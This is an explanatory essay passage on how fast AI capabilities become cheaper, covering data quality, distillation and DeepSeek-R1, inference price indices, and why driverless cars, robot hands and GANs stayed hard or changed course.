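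It is unclear how much of the gain from better data carries over to large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little room to store anything useless. Forethought cites a study claiming that filtering becomes harmful with enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite another comparison, in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of 3 of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 operations. However, Ho observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

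Someone repeating an old result can use public text collections for free, and at small scale that may be the largest saving available. Companies keep the examples they pay experts to write. Test scores may also overstate the improvement from newer data. For example, Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill that nobody measures.

### Distillation and DeepSeek-R1

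Distillation is an extreme form of better data, in which a stronger model, the teacher, writes the training examples. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT language model with 3 per cent of the training compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Training both models takes 103 per cent of BERT's compute, so distillation saves money only for people who can use a teacher that someone else has already paid to train.

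Distillation cannot fully explain falling costs, because Ho and colleagues found a sixfold yearly fall even after excluding known distilled models. But a developer can also distil by accident, because the web now contains a lot of text written by language models. DeepSeek-R1 is an example of how hard it is to separate deliberate distillation from accidental distillation.

OpenAI released a first version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched o1 on many tests of reasoning and mathematics. A later developer could in principle have reached that level by training on o1's answers.

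The best evidence that DeepSeek did something else is an experimental model called R1-Zero. It started from the DeepSeek-V3 base model and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. A program rewarded correct answers in the required format, and the model saw no examples of good reasoning at this stage. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The first version of the paper gave 71.0 per cent instead of 77.9, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes even the lower score as comparable to that of the September version of o1.

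Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained it on thousands of worked examples. Some came from R1-Zero and were corrected by human annotators, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the exact composition remains unknown, so the examples could include another company's outputs. A version trained only on these examples scored 59.0 per cent on the AIME, much better than the base model but well below R1-Zero. The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent, but DeepSeek's method could reach nearly the same level in mathematics without the examples. They may have mattered more for following instructions and writing readable answers, where R1 improved on R1-Zero by much more.

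The strongest evidence for distillation concerns the base model. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in V3's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denies adding such text on purpose in the last phase of pre-training. Learning from those answers could matter a good deal, since reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. However, V3 came out in December 2024, so most of the answers presumably came from models older than o1.

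All of this rests on DeepSeek's own account. If it is accurate, copying o1 was probably not the main reason R1 could reason, though accidental distillation from earlier models may have improved its starting point. DeepSeek also had a strong base model, and o1 had shown that training a model to reason at length was worth trying. An independent team could test this further by repeating R1-Zero's training on a base model whose training data contained no answers from other models.

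Smaller models then improved, clearly because of distillation. DeepSeek used R1 to write training examples for smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* reports that the resulting models did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning, and that the versions with 32 and 70 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematics. Training them this way required R1, or a model as good, to exist first, so followers would lose much of the benefit if leading developers kept their best models private.

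A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that distillation gives only a one-time gain, because once every small model has a teacher, small models improve no faster than large ones. Byrnes replied that the gain continues for a fixed level of performance. A better teacher lets a developer reach the same level with a smaller student, so the student keeps getting cheaper as long as teachers improve.

### Faster code, cheaper chips and a disputed estimate

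Better code makes a chip run closer to its peak speed, so, as Byrnes points out, the gains are limited. The same comment thread lists the share of peak speed reported for large training runs: 46 per cent for PaLM in 2022, 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39 per cent for Llama 4 in 2025. At 40 per cent, perfect code could make training at most 2.5 times faster. Someone who starts with inefficient code can gain much more, perhaps a factor of 20 by Byrnes's guess, but only once. Large developers have to keep improving their code just to stay at 40 per cent, because bigger clusters lose more time to communication between chips.

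Falling hardware prices have no obvious limit in the near term, and they reduce costs by about the same proportion for everyone who rents chips. If computation per dollar grows by 30 per cent a year, the rate Byrnes cites, costs fall by a factor of 14 in ten years. For a small project, that may rival the total savings from better training methods.

People who multiply the gains from better chips by the gains from better methods can count some gains twice if they don't separate the two clearly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that innovations were shifting the relation between cost and capability by "maybe ~4x/year". Byrnes finds it hard to believe that methods alone improve this fast, since a factor of 4 a year would compound to about 16,000 in seven years. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice.

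Byrnes gives two examples of how combining reported gains can overstate progress. In the first, a company runs 10,000 chips at 60 per cent of peak speed. It doubles the number of chips, communication problems reduce the speed to 40 per cent, and clever programming brings it back to 60. The company can now do twice as much computation as before, but someone who multiplies the programmers' 1.5-fold efficiency improvement by the doubling in chips would report a threefold gain. In the second, a new chip handles less precise numbers faster, and engineers change the training program to use it, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. One person may credit the engineers and another the chip, and a forecaster who combines both reports counts the saving twice.

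Readers of his post raised several objections:

- Amodei was estimating the current rate, so nobody should extend it back over seven years. Byrnes doubts that progress is much faster now, because the easiest improvements came first, but the field also has many more researchers than it did in 2020.
- Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of innovations, and one commenter listed more than a dozen others used in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. Gundlach replied that most of these fall outside the period his paper covers. Byrnes raised his own estimate for better learning algorithms since 2018, leaving aside the Transformer itself, from a factor of 3 to 5 to about 10.
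- Amodei may have meant to include better data, in which case a high figure needs no double counting. Byrnes thinks that the wording points the other way.

Another commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two public model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense, and that the published paper doesn't show why. Unpublished methods could explain the difference, and so could Gopher's training text, which drew on about 20 times as much material from books. Either way, leading companies may have advantages that outsiders cannot see, so it is risky for outsiders to rule out a factor of 4.

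Byrnes has shown how double counting could happen but not that Amodei did it. Amodei's words suggest a simpler reading, in which his figure of 4 a year already includes hardware. He says his team's earlier estimate of 1.68 a year leaves out efficiency and hardware, then offers 4 as his guess for the present. If the 4 does include hardware, and hardware accounts for a factor of 1.3, the rest is about 3.1 a year. A forecaster who multiplied Amodei's 4 by the gain from falling chip prices would then be counting hardware twice.

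## How fast does the price of using a capability fall?

Early chatbots began answering at once, so the cost of inference had little effect on what they could do. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, do better on many tasks when they work longer, so a capability may first appear at a price per task that almost nobody would pay. Most estimates that count the whole cost of a task suggest that the lowest cost of reaching a given test score then falls by a factor of 5 to 13 each year.

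Developers can partly choose between paying for training and paying for use. In a test of reasoning over long documents described in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 operations needed ten times as many tokens to match the score of models trained with ten times as much compute.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, shows how slow a first success can be. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, but some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in total. A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems within the contestants' time limit. Neither company published its costs, and a system can save time by running many attempts at once, so these results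 show a fall in waiting time but not necessarily in price.

### Per token, per task and for the provider

AI companies usually charge by the token. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of a million tokens from a model at GPT-3.5's level fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

What a user pays for a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses:

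price per task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task if it writes more tokens. Ignoring input tokens, a model that charges $1 per million output tokens and writes 50,000 of them costs 5 cents per task, while one that charges $5 per million but writes only 4,000 costs 2 cents. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* compares eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8 per cent of the pairs of models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, in one case 28 times as much.

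The price also differs from the provider's own cost. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^16 operations to process a million tokens. A chip doing 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about six minutes, which costs 21 cents if the chip rents for $2 an hour. Epoch AI lists the model's price in December 2024 as 48 cents. The difference doesn't measure profit, because chips often run well below that speed when they generate text, and providers have other expenses.

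Prices can also change when costs do not, since competition can lower them and a shortage of chips can raise them. Epoch AI expects that a shortage would make the best models more expensive while ordinary users moved to smaller ones.

### Token prices at a fixed score

Researchers can track the lowest price of reaching a given test score, just as Scher tracked the least training compute. METR calls this measure "expenditure at fixed score". It has no finite value for a model that cannot reach the score at any price.

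Epoch AI applied this method to token prices on six benchmarks over three years. For example, in March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 cost $0.12 and scored 53 per cent. The price fell about 27-fold a year between those two models, and 40-fold a year on the line Epoch AI fitted through all the record-low prices.

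Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level and benchmark. The highest figure seems to come from matching GPT-4o on the same science questions, where the fitted price fell about 53-fold in seven months, or roughly 900-fold if that rate continued for a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last. Miessler's *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap* cites Epoch AI's central figure as 50-fold a year, rising to 200-fold after January 2024.

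These rates are a poor guide to the price of a task. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) acknowledges in a footnote that the earlier analysis did not account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the tests.

### The price of completing a test

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. The prices came from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages from April 2024 to November 2025, and the token counts from Epoch AI. They then fitted:

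ln(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes each year at a fixed score. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price:

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
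| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) |
| AIME practice problems (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | – |

Each figure is the factor by which the price falls in a year, with a 90 per cent interval. The software result is based on 13 data points and does not rule out a rise in price.

Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used these models to estimate how much of the fall in price came from better methods. They divided the annual factors of 4.6 and 4.7 by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a factor of about 3 a year. That factor includes the effects of distillation and better training data. The 1.43 assumes that hardware costs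 fall by 30 per cent a year. If operations per dollar instead rise by 30 per cent a year, as the title of their source suggests, they should have divided by 1.3, which gives about 3.6.

The choice of models matters more. Across all open-weight models tested on GPQA Diamond, including those that were poor value when they came out, the price of a given score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the interval around that estimate includes no fall at all. The higher rates apply to someone who keeps switching to the best-value model.

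Prices also fell much faster for more capable models. In the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest band.

*The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI by Roodman (2026) with Luke Emberson, gives a newer and larger estimate. They looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, across models, reasoning settings and token limits. The price has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In the report's best-known example, which Tabarrok (2026) repeats in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, scoring about 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question with o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026, roughly a 725-fold fall in under 18 months.

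The price in that example fell about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average, probably because the price of a new capability falls fastest at first. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the report found that the price fell 66 per cent a quarter when a score was first reached and 32 per cent a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. The report suggests that sellers can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall may come from shrinking margins.

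The 13-fold estimate may partly reflect developers tuning models to well-known tests, though Hindustan Times notes that this alone cannot explain the result. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the data begin in 2023, so the report's five-year comparisons depend on extrapolation.

### A price index for the whole market

Most buyers don't switch to the cheapest suitable model every month. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index that covers the whole range of text and code models, as a statistical agency might do for computers. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores:

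ln(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effect measures how prices change when capability stays the same. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell by 0.51 a year, so the price fell by 40 per cent a year, or a factor of 1.7. The factor ranged from 1.4 to 2.4, depending on how Zhu treated errors in the capability scale and which benchmarks he used.

An index that followed each model's own price fell by only 7 per cent a year, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. On the logarithmic scale, the average list price rose slightly, by 0.07 a year, but the improvement in the models was worth 0.58, so the price adjusted for quality fell by 0.51 a year. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall in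 the first seven months of 2026.

This is much slower than 13-fold a year partly because every listing counts equally, even if almost nobody uses it. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, the index fell 7-fold a year when all models counted equally and about 22-fold when they were weighted by tokens used. That sample is small, and the 22-fold estimate has an interval from 5 to 58.

But the lowest price per token in Zhu's data also fell slowly, by a factor of only 1.6 a year among models above the median capability of January 2025. Shorter reasoning may explain part of the conflict with Epoch AI's findings, since using fewer tokens lowers the cost of a task but not the price per token. In an example from Epoch AI, scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December.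 The total cost fell about threefold, so the price per token must have roughly tripled.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but it is unclear from the data whether that price rose or fell. On the logarithmic scale, one version of the index rises by 0.31 a year from April 2025, another rises by 0.79 a year from September 2025, and a third falls by 0.48 a year from March 2026. All three intervals include zero. The main problem is that the number of tokens per task was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and then applied to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version. The new result does not contradict the 13-fold estimate, because his task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest in Epoch AI's data.

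Prices fall slowly within market segments too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which means they fall by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. The models in each segment keep improving, so these figures understate how fast the price of a fixed capability falls.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor of decline |
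|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | Cheapest token at a fixed score | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark, best-value models | 5 to 12 |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13 |
| Zhu | Average list price per token at fixed capability | 1.7 |
| Du | Token price within a market segment | 1.6 to 1.9 |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to someone waiting for a particular task to become affordable, because they include all the tokens used and that buyer can choose the cheapest model that works.

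### The o3 preview and ARC-AGI-1

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver works out the rule behind a puzzle of coloured squares from a few examples. In December 2024 a preview of o3 did far better on it than any earlier language model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an early estimate that the model's most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per task.

A cheaper setting scored about 75 per cent. Ghauri (2025), in *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year*, a short commentary based on ARC Prize's leaderboard, puts its cost at about $200 per task and says that GPT-5.1 reached a similar level for $0.67 a year later:

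$200 / $0.67 ≈ 300

The starting price is uncertain because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize first estimated it at about $20 per task and later raised the estimate to $200. Using the lower estimate, the price fell 30-fold. Even that is faster than the 13-fold average, but this was a new capability, and people chose the example because the fall was so large.

### Does expensive inference delay practical use?

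Old capabilities become cheaper, but the best current performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Holding the cost fixed roughly halved the rate of progress on GPQA Diamond but made much less difference on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the expense of longer reasoning will last. In his view, reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning, so users must pay for that reasoning to benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but the reasoning a model does for each user costs extra.

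Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently, based on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66. Since the second gain was about half the first, reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times as much compute to match the 60-point rise. If that is right, developers will have to rely increasingly on longer reasoning, and progress will slow as this becomes too expensive.

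Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, paying for the extra inference is often more efficient than doing more reinforcement learning. It also agrees that new and harder tasks often need long outputs and can be expensive at first. Its main reply is that the expense doesn't last, because smaller models learn to do what larger ones did, models learn to reason more concisely, and hardware and software improve. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold each year. A task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would then cost as little as $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

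Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis, and better training methods can change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce 10,000 to about 100, so the figure is too sensitive to the slope to support a forecast.

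His concern about the cost of use is harder to dismiss, because the wait for an affordable price depends on both how fast prices fall and how fast the starting prices of new capabilities rise. Suppose the price of a given capability falls 10-fold a year, but each year's new capabilities start out 3 times as expensive as the previous year's. The wait then grows by ln 3 / ln 10, or about half a year, every year. The capabilities people can afford still improve, but only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier. If starting prices rose 18-fold a year, affordable capabilities would improve less than half as fast as the frontier. That could not continue for long, since the starting price of a new task would rise from $10 to about $58,000 in three years.

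Rising costs are less of a problem if the tasks are becoming larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates paying more for the same task from using more compute because the task is bigger. Spending $100 on programming that would take a person a week is better value than spending $10 on a job that would take them ten minutes.

Redwood Research therefore compared the cost of AI with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. Among tasks that models completed, longer ones did not cost more relative to human labour. Progress was also about as fast when the analysis counted only successes below a fixed share of the human cost. This is good evidence that recent progress has not depended mainly on runs too expensive to be useful. It does not show that models are equally efficient at long tasks in general, because they fail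 at many long tasks and those they complete may be the cheaper ones.

Ord seems right that expensive inference can delay the practical use of a new capability, and Epoch AI seems right that the delay is usually short. If the price falls 10-fold a year, a task that costs ten times too much becomes affordable in a year, or in about 17 months if the price falls 5-fold a year.

### Open-weight models and home computers

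Access to a capability depends as much on when an open-weight model matches the frontier as on price. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026, close to the 3.5-month average that Miessler cites, also from Epoch AI. Most leading open-weight models still need several expensive chips, but Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

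Gundlach and colleagues found that, on GPQA Diamond in November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the best choices at low and medium cost, while closed models more often had the lowest error rates.

Models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally useful. Epoch AI says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that models below some minimum size probably cannot be good general agents. Zhu found signs consistent with test questions leaking into training data in six of the nine benchmarks he could check. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the measured gaps between them enough to halve the estimated fall in price under two of his three methods. His capability estimates were also least precise for weaker models, because fewer people test those models.

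A benchmark score also doesn't measure speed. At 50 tokens a second, a home computer would take ten days to generate the 43 million tokens that o4-mini used on FrontierMath, and 28 hours to generate the 5 million that GPT-5.2 used. A company can divide the same work among many chips and finish in minutes. A person with one graphics card may therefore be able to match a benchmark score but be unable to use the capability often enough for their work.

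## Does the difficulty of today's research show that a capability is far off?

A capability can get cheaper only after somebody has achieved it. To predict when that will happen, people often ask the researchers working on it, who usually answer that the work is very hard. Yudkowsky's remark about what one graduate can do in a week was part of a reply to experts who took this difficulty as a sign that human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), was decades away. His reply is good, but it doesn't show that AGI is close.

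### The argument from difficulty

Yudkowsky's essay lists three reasons that heads of AI laboratories gave for expecting a long wait. They did not know how to build AGI with existing tools, they struggled to get even existing systems to work, and they saw every day how stupid those systems still were. The remark about the graduate answers the second reason. The argument runs as follows:

1. Experts find their present work hard and conclude that the goal is far away.
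2. But companies pay experts to do things that are not yet easy. Once a graduate can do a task in a week, the experts move on to something harder.
3. Experts will therefore find their work hard right up to the day they reach the goal.
4. Since the work feels hard whether the goal is two years away or fifty, the feeling is almost no help in telling which it is.

Yudkowsky adds that experts judge the difficulty by the tools they have now, whereas whoever reaches the goal will have better ones.

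Bayes' rule shows how little the feeling should change a forecast:

P(near | hard) = P(hard | near) × P(near) / [P(hard | near) × P(near) + P(hard | far) × P(far)]

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a goal is near. If the work feels hard with a probability of 0.95 when the goal is near and 1 when it is far, the new estimate is

(0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.29

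The forecaster should lower the estimate from 30 per cent to 29. Asking more experts hardly helps. Twenty reports that the work is hard would lower the estimate to 13 per cent if they were independent, but all twenty experts find their work hard for the same reason.

The result depends on the figure of 0.95. If work became noticeably easier in half the cases where the goal was near, the figure would be 0.5 and the estimate would fall to 18 per cent. Yudkowsky's point about what experts get paid for is a good reason to choose a high figure, but nobody seems to have measured the actual value.

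Experts can also report a specific obstacle, which can be good evidence of a long wait even though general difficulty is not. Suppose a robotics team knows that it lacks a sensor it needs, and that such gaps exist in 30 per cent of cases where the goal is near and 80 per cent where it is far. The same calculation then gives a 14 per cent chance that the goal is near.

Yudkowsky uses historical examples to answer the experts' first reason, that they did not know how to build AGI. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. But Yudkowsky chose these cases because success followed, and there are plenty of counterexamples. In a MetaFilter discussion with the same title as the essay,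 *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader objected that AI had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

Another reader compared the wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if an invention has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, the average wait stays at fifty years until it arrives. Someone who says "fifty years" is right about the average but would be wrong to conclude that nothing will happen soon, because the invention has an 18 per cent chance of arriving within ten years.

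### Cheap next and possible next

Achieved capabilities soon become cheap, but that also doesn't mean an unachieved one is close. The catch-up lag starts at the first achievement, so knowing the lag doesn't help anyone predict when that achievement will happen. Collecting more examples like AlexNet, GPT-2 and AlphaFold 2 doesn't help either, because they are all things somebody has already achieved.

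The wait for a first achievement can last decades. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, but neural networks did not become the dominant approach to image recognition until 2012. During those decades, many people declared the approach dead.

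Discounting the difficulty of today's research removes one reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't show that the wait will be short, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that it does. He wrote that it was hard to guess how many further insights AGI would need, and that confident predictions of timing were rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. One reader who expected a longer wait than he did thought AGI would require new theoretical ideas, though she admitted she couldn't say how long those would take. She agreed with his main point that no clear warning would come beforehand.

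### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-known case of a capability that stayed expensive. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. Twenty years later DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held its Urban Challenge, in which cars had to drive about 60 miles through mock city streets with other traffic. Six finished, and many people began to think driverless cars might be practical.

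*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions about driverless cars that senior executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen were due to come true by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had.

Brooks's standard is strict, because he doesn't count a car as driverless if it relies on people elsewhere. At the end of 2025, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying passengers in five American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, and it planned to add five more in 2026. When a car's software can't handle a situation, it can send a request to a remote employee, who might tell the car to turn left instead of right but doesn't steer it. Brooks reports a common belief that cars need this help every few miles, though the companies don't publish the figure. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open.

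Brooks was also too pessimistic in one respect. In 2018 he predicted that, until at least 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. He concedes that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this about eight years before that date, but he objects to the hidden human help and says the cars often don't stop where he asks.

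Waymo's service still struggles with unusual situations. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, adds that Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

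Whether this history contradicts the claim that feats soon become easy depends on the feat. Some of what was impressive in 2007 is now cheap. For about $1,000, a hobbyist can buy a device that runs the open-source program openpilot and steers many ordinary cars along a motorway while the driver watches. Carrying passengers through a city with no driver is much harder. Waymo opened such a service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and more than five years later no graduate could build one in a week. General Motors spent over $10 billion on a rival, Cruise, and closed it in December 2024. Driverless taxi service is a clear counterexample to the strict version of Yudkowsky's claim, and it fits poorly even with his looser "at most a few years".

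### Robot hands

In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand turning the faces of a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out which moves would solve the cube, and a neural network controlled the fingers. OpenAI had trained the network in simulation while varying conditions such as friction and cube size, so that the real hand would resemble one more variation of the simulation. The hand succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts when the solution took 15 turns and 20 per cent when it took 26. OpenAI closed its robotics team within two years.

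The experiment has become much cheaper. In 2022 a team led by NVIDIA used a single machine with eight GPUs to train a different robot hand on an easier task, turning a plain cube to a chosen position. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published the design of the LEAP Hand, which costs about $2,000 to build, whereas the hand OpenAI used costs more than $100,000. A graduate today can therefore do experiments like OpenAI's on a modest budget, as Yudkowsky's claim would suggest.

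But useful robot hands did not follow. When Brooks wrote his predictions in 2018, he saw no improvement over the previous 40 years in the hands that companies deploy, and in 2026 he judged that progress on hands with fingers was still very slow. Suction grippers improved more. A suction cup bends to fit whatever it touches, so the robot has little to control once it has chosen where to place the cup. A hand with fingers has to keep adjusting its force as the object slips or turns.

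Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, expects the present approach to fail however much investors spend on training. In his scorecard, he says developers collect the wrong data and try to learn the wrong thing. They rely heavily on camera data, and their training methods ignore or try to cancel out the forces a robot senses. He predicts deployable dexterity will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

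Brooks has sold thousands of robots to factories, so he knows what customers need, but his present company competes with the approach he criticises. Some evidence counts against his view. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots with simple two-fingered grippers tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. That is real progress in handling unfamiliar places, but it doesn't show that a robot can match a human hand or work all day without mistakes.

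### Adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) became easier for a different reason. Yudkowsky joked that people worried about AGI had never stayed up until two in the morning trying to stabilise a GAN. He also imagined a future in which any graduate could train one on the first attempt.

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator learns to turn random numbers into images that the discriminator will classify as real, while the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Ordinary training lowers a single loss, but here each network's improvement makes the other's task harder, and the two can keep adjusting to each other without settling.

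A simple example with two numbers shows why. Suppose one player changes x to make the product xy smaller, while the other changes y to make it larger:

x ← x − ηy

y ← y + ηx

If both players update at once with learning rate η, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so they spiral away from zero, where they should settle. With η = 0.1, they are 64 per cent further away after 100 steps. Real GANs can also collapse into producing a few nearly identical images that the discriminator misclassifies as real.

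Researchers found ways to limit these problems, such as restricting how sharply the discriminator's output can change. But DeepMind's large BigGAN model still eventually collapsed during training in 2018, so the researchers used copies saved before the collapse.

Diffusion models avoid the contest. The training program adds a known amount of random noise to a real image, and a single network learns to predict the noise:

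loss = (true noise − predicted noise)²

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with pure noise and removing it a little at a time. In 2021, OpenAI's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* reported that this method produced better images than BigGAN. Diffusion models were more reliable to train than GANs, but generating a picture took more computation, because early diffusion models ran the network up to 1,000 times per picture and a GAN runs it once.

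Most developers therefore replaced GANs before anyone had fully solved their training problems. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, from January 2025, describes a GAN that trains stably without most of the old tricks. Developers still use adversarial training inside other systems, for example to make diffusion models work in fewer steps.

By late 2022, five years after Yudkowsky's essay, anyone with a decent graphics card could download the diffusion model Stable Diffusion and make better pictures than the GANs of 2017 could. A different method had made image generation easy, even though most people had stopped trying to perfect GANs. The difficulty of stabilising a GAN was therefore a poor guide to the future of image generation.

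### What keeps a feat expensive

Driverless cars and robot hands both have to work almost every time. If a task has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step it completes the task 90 per cent of the time, and at 99.99 per cent it does so 99 per cent of the time. A demonstration requires only one good attempt, and the developer can choose which attempt to show.

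Rare events make reliability slow to prove. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. For 95 per cent confidence, the distance is

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10^-8) = 275 million miles

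A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. Developers can learn sooner from minor crashes and simulations, but a simulation includes only the events that somebody thought to put in it.

Physical data are also scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody has a comparable record of what fingers feel as they handle objects. Robots have to collect these data in real time, and they wear out and break things. In image generation, researchers could test a new idea on public images within days, and a bad picture did no harm, which may be why they found a replacement for GANs so quickly.

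Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, point to this gap between capability and reliability. A system that does a task correctly nine times out of ten has the capability, but few people would trust it with their money or their safety. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will therefore spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, regardless of benchmark results. Their argument is about when a capability becomes useful, so it can be right even if capabilities are first achieved sooner than experts expect.

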